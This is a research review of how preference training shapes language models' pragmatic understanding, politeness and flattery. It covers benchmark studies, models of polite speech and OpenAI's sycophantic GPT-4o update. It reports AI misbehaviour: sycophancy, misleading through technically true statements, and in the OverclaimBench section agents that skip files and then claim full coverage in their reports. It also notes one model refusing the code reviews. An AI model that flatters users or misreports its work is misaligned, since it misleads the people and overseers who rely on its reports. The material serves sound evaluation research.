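Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. In a later statement, it said that it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when evaluation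 results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try updates early.

The live comparison could not independently check the new reward, because both relied on users judging the answers they received. Someone who enjoyed hearing that a poor business plan was brilliant could approve of the same overclaim both times. The expert testers were better able to notice it because they were judging the model's behavior and had no plan of their own for it to praise.

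## Tests of pragmatic understanding at successive training stages

In tests of pragmatic understanding, a model is given a short exchange and has to identify what one of the speakers meant. High scores are the best evidence that training produces real competence, and comparing the same model's scores at successive stages indicates which stage is responsible.

### Yes or no from an indirect reply

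A few years ago, most language models could barely interpret indirect answers. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which one person asks a yes-or-no question and the other answers indirectly. For example, "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" means no. The researchers made two versions of each exchange, one ending in "which means yes" and the other in "which means no", and counted the model as right if it gave the correct version the higher probability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not expose their probabilities, so the researchers used their written answers instead. Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

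Without any worked examples in the prompt, models that had only been pre-trained scored between 51% and 61%. Models fine-tuned on conversations, or on standard datasets with one instruction per dataset, did no better. Models whose developers had written a separate instruction for each training example did much better. GPT-4 scored 81.8%, and 86.5% when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning, which is level with the human average. In one exchange, a person asks whether there is a bus to the station and the other replies "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 misread this reply with all six wordings of the prompt, but understood it with five of them when it reasoned first.

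These results do not show what preference training contributed, because OpenAI had not published how it trained the models. The cleanest comparison is between two models from another developer, Cohere. According to Ruis and colleagues, the only difference between them is that one was instruction-tuned, with a separate instruction for each training example. Tuning raised the score from 58.5% to 60.2% with no examples in the prompt, and from 65.1% to 75.4% with five. The prompt examples mostly taught the tuned model the answer format, since it did as well when their answers were random. This comparison shows the effect of instruction tuning but leaves the effect of human preferences open.

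GPT-4's lead over the tuned Cohere model came mainly from exchanges that need little context. For example, "Some" in reply to "You know all these people?" means "not all" in almost any setting. The two models had similar scores on exchanges where the meaning depends on the situation, such as answering an offer of a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early".

### Two replies about the gym

Indirect replies convey more than yes or no. Later researchers could study them using open models whose developers had released a version from every training stage. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 1,300 items that ask why a speaker chose one reply over another. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks "Are you going to the gym?" The other could answer "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever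 do anything else on a Friday?" Both answers mean yes, but the first is a candid admission and the second is a joke that assumes some familiarity. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and when someone might prefer it to the other.

GPT-4o wrote 1,298 draft items with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 they all approved, then doubled that number by swapping the two replies in each item. Each model wrote one paragraph per item, and GPT-4.1 scored it from 1 to 10 on how well it captured the reference explanation. Separately, GPT-4.1 compared paragraphs from two versions of the same model and chose the better one.

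Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10. After DPO, models generally scored 8 or more. The comparisons between versions gave these results:

| Model | Fine-tuned version beat base | DPO version beat fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE (7B, of which 1B active) | 67.6% | 55.3% |
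| Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 training | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Tülu 3 training | 61.3% | 90.4% |

This is considerably better evidence than a comparison of finished products, because the versions of each model share the same pre-training and all received the same prompt. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in all six cases, with win rates from 55.3% for OLMoE to more than 90% for the two largest models. It also beat the base model in 80% to 90% of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning was less dependable, since the base version of OLMo-2 32B beat its fine-tuned successor.

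In one published example, the responses improved in substance. A painter carrying a heavy tray calls to his brother, "Can you move the ladder?" The brother could say "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" or "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo-2 7B wrote that the speaker of the second reply was not necessarily offering to help, although that reply includes an offer to move the ladder. The fine-tuned version did not discuss this reply, so it avoided the mistake. The DPO version correctly said that the speaker acknowledges an oversight and then offers to fix it, and explained why the more immediate first reply might reassure someone with his hands full.

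### How much was there before

Much of the ability precedes preference training. Yu and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test on recent base models, without examples in the prompt:

| Base model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (tested by Ruis and colleagues) | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 75.5% |

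The best of these models scores about 70% of the way from guessing to the human average, compared with about 21% for GPT-3. Pre-training alone can now produce this skill, although it was reasonable to conclude otherwise from the models of 2022. Pre-training also seems to affect scores on the explanation test. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48, while the larger OLMo-2 7B, trained on 4 trillion, averaged 6.13.

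Some of the improvement on the yes-or-no test may come from models having seen its items in training, because the exchanges have been public since 2020. The researchers also reported only base models in this replication, so we can't tell from it how much DPO would add on a test with fixed right answers. That comparison would have been useful because a model can't raise its score on such a test by writing a better paragraph.

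### Whether a better paragraph means better understanding

In the explanation test, a grader scores the model's written answers, and DPO trains a model to write answers that graders prefer. If DPO mainly made the explanations fuller and smoother, some of the rise from 6 to 8 would reflect surface fluency.

Length is one reason for concern. Yu and colleagues give two examples in which a fine-tuned model and its DPO successor explain the same reply. The DPO explanation is about 180 words to the fine-tuned model's 120 in the ladder example, and about 160 to 95 in the other, where an instructor calms a nervous skydiver. The longer explanations contain more, including a contrast with the alternative reply, which the question asks for. But the researchers report no correction for length, and they told GPT-4.1 to ignore format without mentioning length.

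The reference explanations also have a recognisable style. They mention tone, rapport and sincerity, and usually explain why "a speaker might prefer this reply". GPT-4o wrote them and its successor GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so a model that has learned to write like an OpenAI assistant may match the references more closely without understanding the speaker any better. The OLMo-2 models also went through DPO on the Tülu 3 preference collection, which is not purely human data. If an AI judge's preferences shaped that training, similar preferences in the test's judge would inflate the models' scores. The researchers acknowledge another limit, which is that all the models tested at every stage come from one organisation, the Allen Institute for AI.

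To check GPT-4.1's judgments, two trained annotators rated 150 explanations and compared 150 pairs. Their pairwise choices agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's (kappa 0.56 to 0.73). Their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at about 0.85 for base and fine-tuned models but at 0.65 for DPO models. The DPO correlation may be lower only because those scores are bunched near the top of the scale, leaving less variation to rank. These results make it unlikely that the improvement exists only in GPT-4.1's scores. However, the annotators and GPT-4.1 may both have rewarded polish, as the crowdworkers did when they overlooked errors in assertive answers.

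A simple control would score each explanation against the reference for the other reply. An explanation of the gym joke should match the reference for the joke far better than the reference for the candid admission. General remarks about warmth and rapport would match both about equally. If such remarks became more common after DPO, the average score would overstate the gain in understanding.

Polish probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The base model misread the ladder reply, which is an error of content, and DPO won by large margins in most families. Preference training of this kind seems to improve the ability to explain what a speaker is doing, but this test probably overstates the improvement.

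### The same question in another setting

A test that keeps the words fixed and changes the situation is harder to pass with fluent generalities. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with everyday questions. When a timid guest asks a host beside a draughty window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. From someone else, the same question could be an offer to turn on the heater or advice to put on a jacket. The model reads the question and the situation, then picks one of five interpretations, each of which would fit the question in some setting.

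On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. Random guessing would score 20%. Some errors came from reading too much into the words. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

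The gap partly reflects how Arai and Ren chose the items. They looked for cases where models and annotators disagreed, or where annotators rejected the meaning GPT-4o intended when it wrote the item. On the hard items, the annotators' consensus matched GPT-4o's intended meaning 27% of the time, compared with 94% on the rest. So these models don't misread a third of ordinary questions, but the hard items show that a highly trained chat model can still miss cues that most people agree on, even after scoring near human level on simpler tests. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

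### Explaining and speaking

None of these scores measures how well a model chooses its own words. For instance, Mistral's timing of questions and acknowledgements got worse after DPO. Measuring how well a model chooses polite wording also requires a separate test of the model as a speaker.

Arai and Ren found the opposite gap. Given an intention and some guidance, leading models could write a plausible scenario in which a question would convey that intention, but they often failed to infer the implied meaning when they read such a scenario. This is another reason not to treat pragmatic competence as a single skill, although writing to a specification is still different from deciding what a particular listener needs. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues used a communication game to test the same models on both producing and interpreting language.

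Better understanding can also help a speaker mislead, as with the shop assistant that said its vacuum cleaner "may meet your requirement". A model that predicts more accurately what a listener will infer is better equipped both to be tactful and to mislead without stating a falsehood. Which it does depends on what the training rewards. The gains after DPO are therefore compatible with the rise in selective truths that Liang and colleagues measured.

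### Preference training aimed at social meaning

Ordinary preference data rarely single out pragmatics, so some researchers have chosen data or rewards that do. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, evaluated models on free-form answers and trained them with preference optimisation. According to Yu and colleagues, the paper argues that this training improves pragmatic ability without harming general performance. The strongest version restricted DPO to some of the model's layers and used SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations with human-labelled answers. These labels reflect people's judgements about what a social situation means, so they are closer to pragmatic understanding than a rater's general preference for one reply.

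The method did not transfer well to newer models. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to two Qwen3 models and evaluated them on the tests already described and on PragMega, a set of questions about several kinds of implied meaning.

| Test | Qwen3 8B: original → after DPO | Qwen3 14B: original → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 73.4% → 67.5% | 81.7% → 77.5% |
| Yes-or-no replies | 80.3% → 80.0% | 82.7% → 83.5% |
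| Explaining a choice of reply (out of 10) | 7.24 → 7.24 | 7.78 → 7.71 |

The PragMega scores have standard errors of around 3 points, so the drops may be partly noise, but there is no sign of a general gain. This was not an exact replication. Qwen3 models reason before they answer, so Park and colleagues had to generate reasoning for the training data by showing the model the right answers. The Qwen3 models had also already been trained extensively, which left less for a small social dataset to add.

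Their own method, which uses no human-labeled training data, did better. The model writes short situations, each with an implied meaning, a question and an answer, then filters out the poor ones. Next it learns to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. For example, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." He would probably have said yes if he could come, so he more likely means no. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model's own judge marks as correct.

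After this training, the 8B model's PragMega score rose from 73.4% to 80.5% and the 14B model's from 81.7% to 85.8%. The 14B model reached 86.5% on the yes-or-no replies, about the same as the human average. A version of the method without the explicit comparison produced more than half of the PragMega gain in both models. Performance on general knowledge and mathematics did not fall much.

The judge agreed with the human consensus on only 80 of 100 examples that people reviewed. But it only has to compare the answer with a reference and decide whether the interpretation is right, so an appealing answer with the wrong interpretation should receive a low reward. Together with the poor results from the adapted DPO method, this suggests that a reward can improve pragmatic understanding when the grader checks the meaning, and that preference data with a social theme is not enough. The result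 concerns how well a model understands what it reads, and there is no evidence yet on how such a model reports its own work.

### Reddit votes as a reward

Data on social approval is much more plentiful than labelled interpretations. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on votes from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down, hoping that a model could learn from the votes to "read the room". Their data covered about 400,000 comments in 14,000 communities. To adjust for audience size, they labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. A model with a billion parameters predicted this label from the conversation with about 71% accuracy.

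They then used its predictions as the reward for six small and mid-sized models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families. In one condition, the models were trained on a curated collection of ordinary chat, so Reddit influenced them only through the reward. In the other, they were trained on Reddit conversations.

The gains were small. Scores for recognising humour rose in all six models, but by less than 0.03, and they stayed between 0.50 and 0.54. If guessing would score 0.5, as the base models' scores suggest, the trained models could still barely recognise humour. Sentiment classification improved in five of six models after training on ordinary chat, with the largest rise from 0.376 to 0.429, but in only one after training on Reddit conversations. Neither task tests whether the model's own replies suit the listener, so the results are weak support for the claim that the models learned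 to adapt to their listeners.

But all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, after training on ordinary chat. Llama 8B fell from −23.0 to −36.2, on a scale where higher is better. All three Pythia models improved when trained on Reddit conversations, which contradicts the paper's summary, which reports a loss of factuality in every condition. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only slightly, so the drop on TruthfulQA was not simply due to lost knowledge.

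Scott and Roberts conclude that a tension between social approval and accuracy is built into the votes. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's account of the flattery in GPT-4o. However, they did not run the same training with a reward unrelated to votes, and the Pythia results suggest the opposite. Training on ordinary chat also reduced toxic text in five of the six models and agreement with users' opinions in five, so the reward model learned to reward more than pandering.

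The difficulty with the whole approach is that votes may measure popularity rather than fit. The researchers give the example of a discussion about why people have become incurious when they have so much information at hand. One user writes that curiosity isn't gone, it just competes with easier pleasures. Another makes nearly the same point more neatly, writing "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning", and this comment is labelled as rewarding. Voters may have liked how well it fitted the conversation, its phrasing, or the opinion itself, but the label is the same in each case.

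A further experiment suggests that popularity is a large part of the signal. Scott and Roberts gave a second reward model the name of the community and the time of posting. It predicted votes better, and accuracy, F1 and a related measure all rose by about 3 to 4%. But Falcon 1B, trained on this reward, scored worse than its base version on humour and became more toxic and more likely to agree with users. Where and when someone posts a comment affects its votes, whatever the comment contributes. A reward model can therefore get better at predicting approval while learning less about appropriate speech. Leaving out the community and the time removes two shortcuts, but others remain in the text, such as a popular opinion.

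Reddit votes are also poorly suited to this purpose because most come from onlookers, while the person a reply addresses has at most one vote. A sharp put-down can entertain onlookers but be useless to the person who asked for help. By contrast, an agent's final report usually has a single reader who needs to know what happened.

### A comparison of commercial models

*Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a small, preliminary workshop study from 2025, suggests that commercial models do not necessarily improve at pragmatic inference from one release to the next. It compared versions of GPT and Claude Opus 4 using prompts based on an earlier experiment with people. Such tests often use words like "some". If every guest has left, "some guests have left" is literally true, but a reader who infers "not all" may call it false.

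In one experiment, the models were told to switch from a pragmatic to a literal reading, which should make them answer "false" less often. People's rate of "false" answers had dropped by about 7%. GPT-3.5's dropped by about 3%, GPT-4o's by 1.5%, Claude Opus 4's by 1% and GPT-4.1's not at all. In another experiment, the prompts made words like "some" matter more to the conversation. GPT-4.1's answers changed by 24.6% and GPT-3.5's by about 3%, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 showed no clear effect. None of the models responded to whether a statement would threaten or boost someone's social standing.

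The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that newer models have declined and that GPT-3.5 is the most competent of the four. The differences in the experiment that favours GPT-3.5 are a few percentage points, and the published abstract gives no sample sizes. The abstract also contradicts itself about the experiment on context. It first says that GPT-4.1 succeeded and GPT-4o did not, then says that GPT-4o was the one that succeeded. All four models had gone through alignment training, and they differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training even if the decline is real. Perhaps the most interesting result is that the models did not respond to social standing, because sparing someone's feelings is a common reason to speak indirectly.

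## Polite and indirect speech measured against a model of human speakers

Telling the truth often conflicts with sparing someone's feelings, and people handle the conflict in fairly regular ways. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) described those regularities with a mathematical model. Other researchers have since fitted it to language models at successive points in preference training, which may show whether training makes them more or less direct.

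### A listener and two speakers

The polite-speech model is a Rational Speech Act model, a type in which speakers choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. In this one, someone asks for an opinion of their work, such as a cake, and the speaker knows what rating *s* it deserves. The simplest listener, *L*₀, takes each phrase literally and considers only the ratings it fits.

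The first speaker weighs informing this listener against pleasing him. For her, a phrase *u* has the utility

$$U(u;s,\phi) = \phi\,\ln P_{L_0}(s|u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{L_0}(\cdot|u)}[V(s')] - C(u)$$

The logarithm measures informativeness. It is 0 when the listener can infer the exact rating from the phrase, and falls as he becomes less likely to guess it. The next term is the average value, to him, of the ratings he still considers possible. Yoon and colleagues set the value *V* of a rating equal to its number. *C* is a small penalty for longer phrases. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who only wants to please, to 1, for one who only wants to inform. The speaker tends to choose the phrase with the highest utility, and the parameter α sets how consistently she does so.

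As an illustration, suppose a cake deserves 1 star and the listener thinks ratings of 1 and 3 equally likely. "Terrible" fits only the 1, while "not amazing" fits both. Ignoring the cost of words gives:

| Phrase | Informativeness | Expected social value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | log 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 − φ |
| "Not amazing" | log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 | 2 | 2(1 − φ) − 0.69φ |

The indirect phrase scores higher when 1 − φ exceeds 0.69φ, that is, when φ is below about 0.59. This threshold applies only to the example. If each star were worth twice as much to the baker, the threshold would rise to about 0.74, so a value of φ has meaning only relative to a particular rating scale.

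Tactfully calling a 1-star cake "not amazing" also misleads the baker more when he expects candour. If he assumes that the speaker only wants to inform him, he reasons that she would probably have called a 1-star cake "terrible". With α at 1, hearing "not amazing" then lowers his estimate of the probability that the cake deserves 1 star from 50% to 25%. His estimate stays at 50% if he assumes that she only wants to please him, because he then learns nothing from the phrase.

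The second speaker also cares how her balance of honesty and kindness looks. She addresses a shrewder listener, who asks himself whether she was just being nice and infers both the rating and her φ. Her utility has three weighted parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pres}}U_{\text{pres}} - C$$

The first two terms are informing and pleasing, now calculated for the shrewder listener. The third, presentation, increases with the probability that this listener infers a particular φ for the speaker. In the full model, φ is therefore the balance the speaker wants to appear to have, while the ω weights describe what drives her choice. A speaker who wants to look honest says "terrible", because the listener wouldn't attribute that word to kindness. One who wants to look both honest and kind prefers phrases like "not terrible".

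### What people chose

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 participants in the United States. Each read twelve scenarios that gave the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and a goal of being informative, making the listener feel good, or both. Participants then combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which made eight possible phrases. When the work was poor, they used "wasn't" more often with both goals together than with either alone. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under any version missing one or more of its three parts.

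| Speaker's goal | Informing (ω_inf) | Pleasing (ω_soc) | Presentation (ω_pres) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Presentation had the largest weight under every goal, although the instructions never mentioned it.

These figures describe what people do, which isn't always a good standard for an assistant, because one that matched people's choices perfectly could still tell a poet something untrue. For a poem that deserved no hearts, participants who wanted to be both kind and informative favoured "not terrible" and "not bad". Both are literally false, whereas "not amazing" would have been vague but true.

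### Eight training runs

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave language models the same kind of scenario. Each model read, for example, that someone had baked a cake and that the speaker thought it deserved 1 star out of 5. It then chose one of the eight phrases, listed in random order. The researchers also asked each model whether each phrase fitted each rating, so that the analysis used the model's own understanding of the words. They then estimated the weights that best explained its choices.

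The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They used two methods, DPO and PPO, for a total of eight set-ups. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human choices and focuses on helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback is synthetic and was designed to target instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. In each run, they first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then measured the model at regular intervals during preference training.

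With PPO, φ moved to about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset. With DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 on both datasets, while Llama's stayed lower but still leaned towards informing. HH-RLHF led to more weight on pleasing, and UltraFeedback to more weight on informing. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method, since the two models still differed after training on the same data. Christian and colleagues found that reward models are similarly influenced by the models they start from.

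The trained models' 0.7 doesn't show that they are blunter than people, whose values were 0.36 to 0.49, because the two setups differed. People rated on a scale of 0 to 3 hearts and had a stated goal, while these models used 1 to 5 stars and had none. The researchers also dropped the penalty for longer phrases. As the cake example shows, the same choice of words gives a different φ when the values of the ratings change. The fitted values are more useful for comparing training runs with each other.

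When Murthy and colleagues told versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the models' φ fell sharply. Stated goals changed the models' behaviour more than they had changed people's. A developer's instructions can therefore make a finished assistant much less direct, whatever its training encouraged. With no goal stated, versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not.

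The researchers also propose identifying sycophancy by a low φ, a high weight on presentation, and low weights on informing and pleasing. The models showed this pattern when told to put the listener's feelings first. The researchers have not yet tested for it in a model deliberately trained to flatter.

### Did the training penalise indirectness?

Training on the human choices in HH-RLHF left the models with more weight on pleasing, while training on the synthetic preferences in UltraFeedback left them with more on informing. If preference signals generally penalised indirectness, both datasets should have moved the models towards informing to a similar degree, so a signal's effect on indirectness seems to depend on which qualities its raters or designers emphasise.

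The common value of 0.7 under PPO may come from the reward model, which is a simpler and probably better explanation than a general human taste for directness. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whichever dataset they trained on. ArmoRM had also learned from parts of both datasets, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

The fits have two other limits. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the runs don't show what happens when a model first trains on preferences. Also, φ has little effect on a speaker's words if she puts little weight on presentation. The weight on presentation was lower for Qwen than for Llama, so Qwen's φ of almost 1 does not mean that it was almost always blunt.

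The scenarios also omit what the listener will do with the answer, which is a bigger gap for the question of misplaced indirectness. "Not amazing" may be a harmless reply to someone who bakes for fun, but it is a poor one to a baker about to serve the same cake to two hundred wedding guests. A better test would vary the stakes and check whether the weight on informing rises with them.

The preference data also suggest a weak and uneven effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Such a preference could teach a model some tact without teaching it to flatter everyone, although user ratings seem to have contributed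 to flattery in GPT-4o.

### Tuned models on the original scale

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, kept the original scale of hearts, so their results are easier to compare with people's. They gave the scenarios and eight phrases to several models, including both the base and instruction-tuned versions of four. The smallest of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, often failed to do the task at all, and neither version's choices resembled people's. The table shows how closely the other three models' choices correlated with people's, before and after tuning.

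| Model | Informative goal | Kind goal | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.66 → 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.19 → −0.08 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.18 → 0.32 |

All three models came closer to people when they had to be both kind and informative. After tuning, all three matched people least when the goal was only to inform. Zhao and Hawkins note that models sometimes softened their words where people would say "was bad" and suggest that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may be responsible.

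That conclusion depends on the measure. When the researchers correlated the ranks of the choices instead of their probabilities, the tuned Llama and the tuned Mixtral each matched people best on the informative goal. Llama's correlation was 0.86 on that goal, compared with 0.67 for kindness and 0.66 for both goals together. Tuning also includes more than preference training, so the table can't isolate the effect of raters' choices.

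The models' default behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Without a stated goal, most models behaved much as they did under the combined goal, but GPT-4o ranked the phrases almost exactly as it did when told to be informative. The shorter conference version, *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, concludes that it is difficult to say which goals the models pursue by default.

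### Replies in their own words

Eight phrases leave out most of the ways people can be tactful, so in a second experiment Zhao and Hawkins asked 156 people in the US and UK to write what the speaker would say. The 208 scenarios combined 13 stories with four ratings and four goal conditions, one of which stated no goal. Each person replied to four scenarios, which gave three human replies per scenario. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote one reply per scenario, with instructions to be as short as possible. Another 156 people then compared pairs of replies.

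These judges preferred the model's reply to the human one 66% of the time. The preference was strongest when the goal was to inform, at about 72%, and weakest with no stated goal, at about 58%. The models seemed to adapt well to the goal. Judges chose a model's reply written for the stated goal over its reply for a different goal 75% of the time, compared with 66% for human replies.

Linguists distinguish positive politeness, such as compliments and shows of interest, from negative politeness, which uses hedges and indirect wording to avoid imposing on the listener. People and models gave more compliments as the work improved. But when the work was good, people cut back on hedges and indirect wording more than the models did, especially when the goal was to inform. For a poem worth two hearts, one person wrote that it had merit and was "pretty good". A model wrote that it liked most of the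 poem but saw "room for improvement in a few places". A poet could read the model's reply as a worse review than intended.

The overall difference in strategy was statistically significant but small. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the strategies, and the researchers checked every label by hand. They acknowledge that others might label many cases differently. Negated phrases such as "wasn't terrible" appeared in only 35 of the 1,248 replies, so tests based on the eight phrases cover a small part of ordinary politeness.

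### Whether the preferred reply is the appropriate one

Zhao and Hawkins found no significant difference in strategy between the replies judges preferred and those they rejected. A classifier could tell these two groups apart only 54% of the time, but it distinguished human from model replies 83% of the time. The researchers suspect that judges overlooked the ratings and goals and chose whatever sounded nicer. This can't be the whole explanation, because judges usually favoured replies that fitted the stated goal and rating. Nobody has shown what made the models' replies more attractive.

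The judges also could not be misled as a listener can, because they saw the true rating before comparing the replies. For a poem that deserved no hearts, one model's reply praised the poet's effort and mentioned "a lot of potential", but suggested work on rhythm and flow. The human reply called her talented and said that with more effort the poem would be "superb". A judge who knows the rating can appreciate either reply as kind, but the poet might reasonably conclude from either that she had nearly succeeded.

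So a preference for the model's reply doesn't show that it communicated better. A more direct test would show a new group only the replies and ask them to guess the rating. If they guessed well, the indirectness would have worked as people intend it to. If they consistently guessed too high, the replies would have protected the poet's feelings without giving her the information she asked for. *ELEPHANT* (2025) treats such cases as social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of a user's self-image and which can include indirectness and avoiding conflict. Someone still has to decide how much protection is excessive.

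Readers from different countries may also understand the same words differently. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked British and American participants to interpret sentences with words such as "quite" and "very". The British participants took "quite" as weaker than the Americans did, but only with negative words such as "difficult" or "concerned". If an assistant writes "I'm quite concerned about this result", an American reader may therefore take it as a stronger warning than a British reader would. If developers pool ratings from both countries, the reward model learns an average that may suit neither group.

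Machino and colleagues also extended the polite-speech model to these data. The best fit let both the meanings of words and the weights on informing and brevity differ between countries. Removing the term for pleasing the listener hardly worsened the fit, even though participants' politeness ratings helped predict how they interpreted the sentences. The researchers suggest that the ratings may have been a poor measure of social value, or that using one weight per country may hide too much variation. The three-part formula that worked well for American speakers therefore doesn't necessarily explain how listeners elsewhere understand polite words.

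A reply can sound polite and still break another culture's rules. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tested language models on taarof, a Persian system of etiquette. In one scenario, a colleague in Iran offers to share their lunch, and the model accepts with warm thanks. The reply is polite by general standards, but taarof calls for an initial refusal. A rater unfamiliar with the custom would have no reason to mark the reply down, so American and British raters' preferences are weak evidence that a reply would be appropriate in Iran.

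AI judges may not solve the problem, because they can also rely on polite-sounding words. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts checked a language model's assessments of politeness. They found that the model was reliable on plain markers such as "please" and "thank you", but too often counted "I think", "maybe" and "could you" as signs of politeness. It was also less reliable when politeness was indirect or depended on culture. An AI judge with the same weakness could reward an assistant for adding a hedge that the listener doesn't need.

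## Whether agents' reports match their logs

Logs record what an agent did, so researchers can check its final report against them. Researchers who study politeness have no such record of what a speaker really thought of a poem, for example, so they have to supply the true opinion themselves. Several research groups have compared agents' final reports with what the agents did, using benchmark tasks, broken tools and the sessions of working developers.

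### Five reviews and their untouched files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five reviews that resemble the ten-files example on a larger scale. Three concern code: 100 files of a billing service, 100 files of infrastructure configuration, and 221 files of a payments service awaiting release. In another, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the last it turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan. The agent writes a one-page brief for each review. The prompts do not pressure the agent to mislead anyone, and the files for each review fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested.

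The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their developers' command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. They ran each model twenty times on each review. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, they identified the lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counts as touched if any of its unique lines appears in the output of a tool call, so one line of a long file is enough. Listing the file's name in a directory doesn't count. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI judge then compared the report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files.

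| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
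| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60 of 100 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 of 100 | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57 of 100 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

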